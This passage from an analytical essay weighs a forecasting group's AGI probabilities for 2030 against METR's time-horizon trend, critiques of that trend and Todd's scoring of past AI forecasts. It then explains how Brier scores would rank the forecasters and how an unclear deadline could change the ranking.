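The projection depends mostly on the doubling time, which seems fairly reliable. METR treats the time that people need for each task as exactly known, although some estimates rest on few successful attempts or none. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that would move the projected date by only about four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled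 people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

A more serious doubt is whether these tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of how long a task AI can handle, based on METR's measure, with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times the length AI could handle at OpenAI and 41 times the length at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so AI's performance on real work would be 18 months behind if it improved at the same pace. Naam found that OpenAI's figure was growing much more slowly than METR's trend would predict, which would make the delay keep increasing.

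METR's results also show weaker performance where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A well-informed judge could ask about tasks like these in a Turing test.

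In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored past forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Some of the errors were large. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had solved 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026,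 but it had reached $100 billion by July.

Todd doesn't list Samotsvety among the groups that have been scored, and its last joint AGI forecast was more than two years old when the 18 months began. The closest thing to a scored Samotsvety forecast is *AI 2027*, which Lifland co-wrote. Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts, although it was also sometimes cautious. For example, the leading AI company in its scenario earned revenue at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion.

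Todd's results still support the group indirectly, because Samotsvety expected AGI much sooner than superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament, and forecasters have mostly erred by expecting too little progress. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. The passing years alone would justify a drop from 31% to 23%, but this evidence is strong enough to outweigh that. It favours F1 and F6, who gave the highest probabilities for 2030, over F8 and F9. It would count for less if the "spirit" of the definition were economic, since Todd also notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment by now.

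### How the 2030 forecasts will score

Readers can give each forecast a Brier score once they know whether AGI arrived by 2030. The score is (p − outcome)², where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if AGI arrived by then and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Good Judgment Open uses a version that gives scores twice as large.

| Forecast for 2030 | Score if AGI arrives | Score if it doesn't |
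|---|---|---|
| F6 (40%) | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Group's mean (31%) | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| F8 (20%) | 0.64 | 0.04 |

F6 will score better than F8 if AGI arrives by 2030 and worse if it doesn't, but neither result would show which of them was well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. One event can't show that, because it either happens or doesn't.

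If the evidence available in January 2023 justified a 20% chance, F8's forecast was exactly right, but F6 would still get the better score one time in five. Over many such questions, F8 would average 0.16 and F6 0.20. That difference of 0.04 is much smaller than the gap on a single question, which would be 0.28 or 0.12 depending on the outcome. It would take roughly 60 unrelated questions of this kind to distinguish F8's better judgement from luck.

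A single outcome would still be some evidence. F6 gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 and F8 gave it 20%, so its arrival by then would double a reader's odds on F6 over F8. If it didn't arrive by then, the odds on F8 over F6 would rise by a third (80% divided by 60%). But the forecasters' other answers wouldn't add independent tests, because a single event, such as AGI arriving in 2029, could settle all 24 of the group's probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

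### An unclear deadline and some unpublished notes

Scoring also requires a deadline, and "by 2030" could mean the start or the end of that year. Yagudin and colleagues specified that the September survey's 20-year period ended in late 2042, but gave no month for 2030. The group's average forecast rises from 10% by 2026 to 31% by 2030, or about five percentage points a year, so moving the deadline from the start of 2030 to the end would change the probability by roughly that much.

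The choice of deadline could also reverse the ranking. If AGI arrives in June 2030, F6 scores 0.36 and F8 scores 0.64 under the later deadline, but they score 0.16 and 0.04 under the earlier one. The members could still say which deadline they meant, and their answer would be more credible if they gave it well before 2030.

Readers could have scored shorter-term forecasts sooner. MichaelStJules, the commenter who asked about one-year forecasts, pointed out that they would help people decide how much weight to give the group and each of its members. But Yagudin, replying under the post he wrote with colleagues, said he didn't intend to use the forum to share the "soft expectations" for the next generation of language models.

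OpenAI released GPT-4 less than two months later, so readers could have started checking those expectations that spring. The expectations came from only one member and may have been too vague for a Brier score. But if Yagudin still has the dated notes, publishing them would let readers compare what a Samotsvety forecaster expected from AI in early 2023 with what happened.
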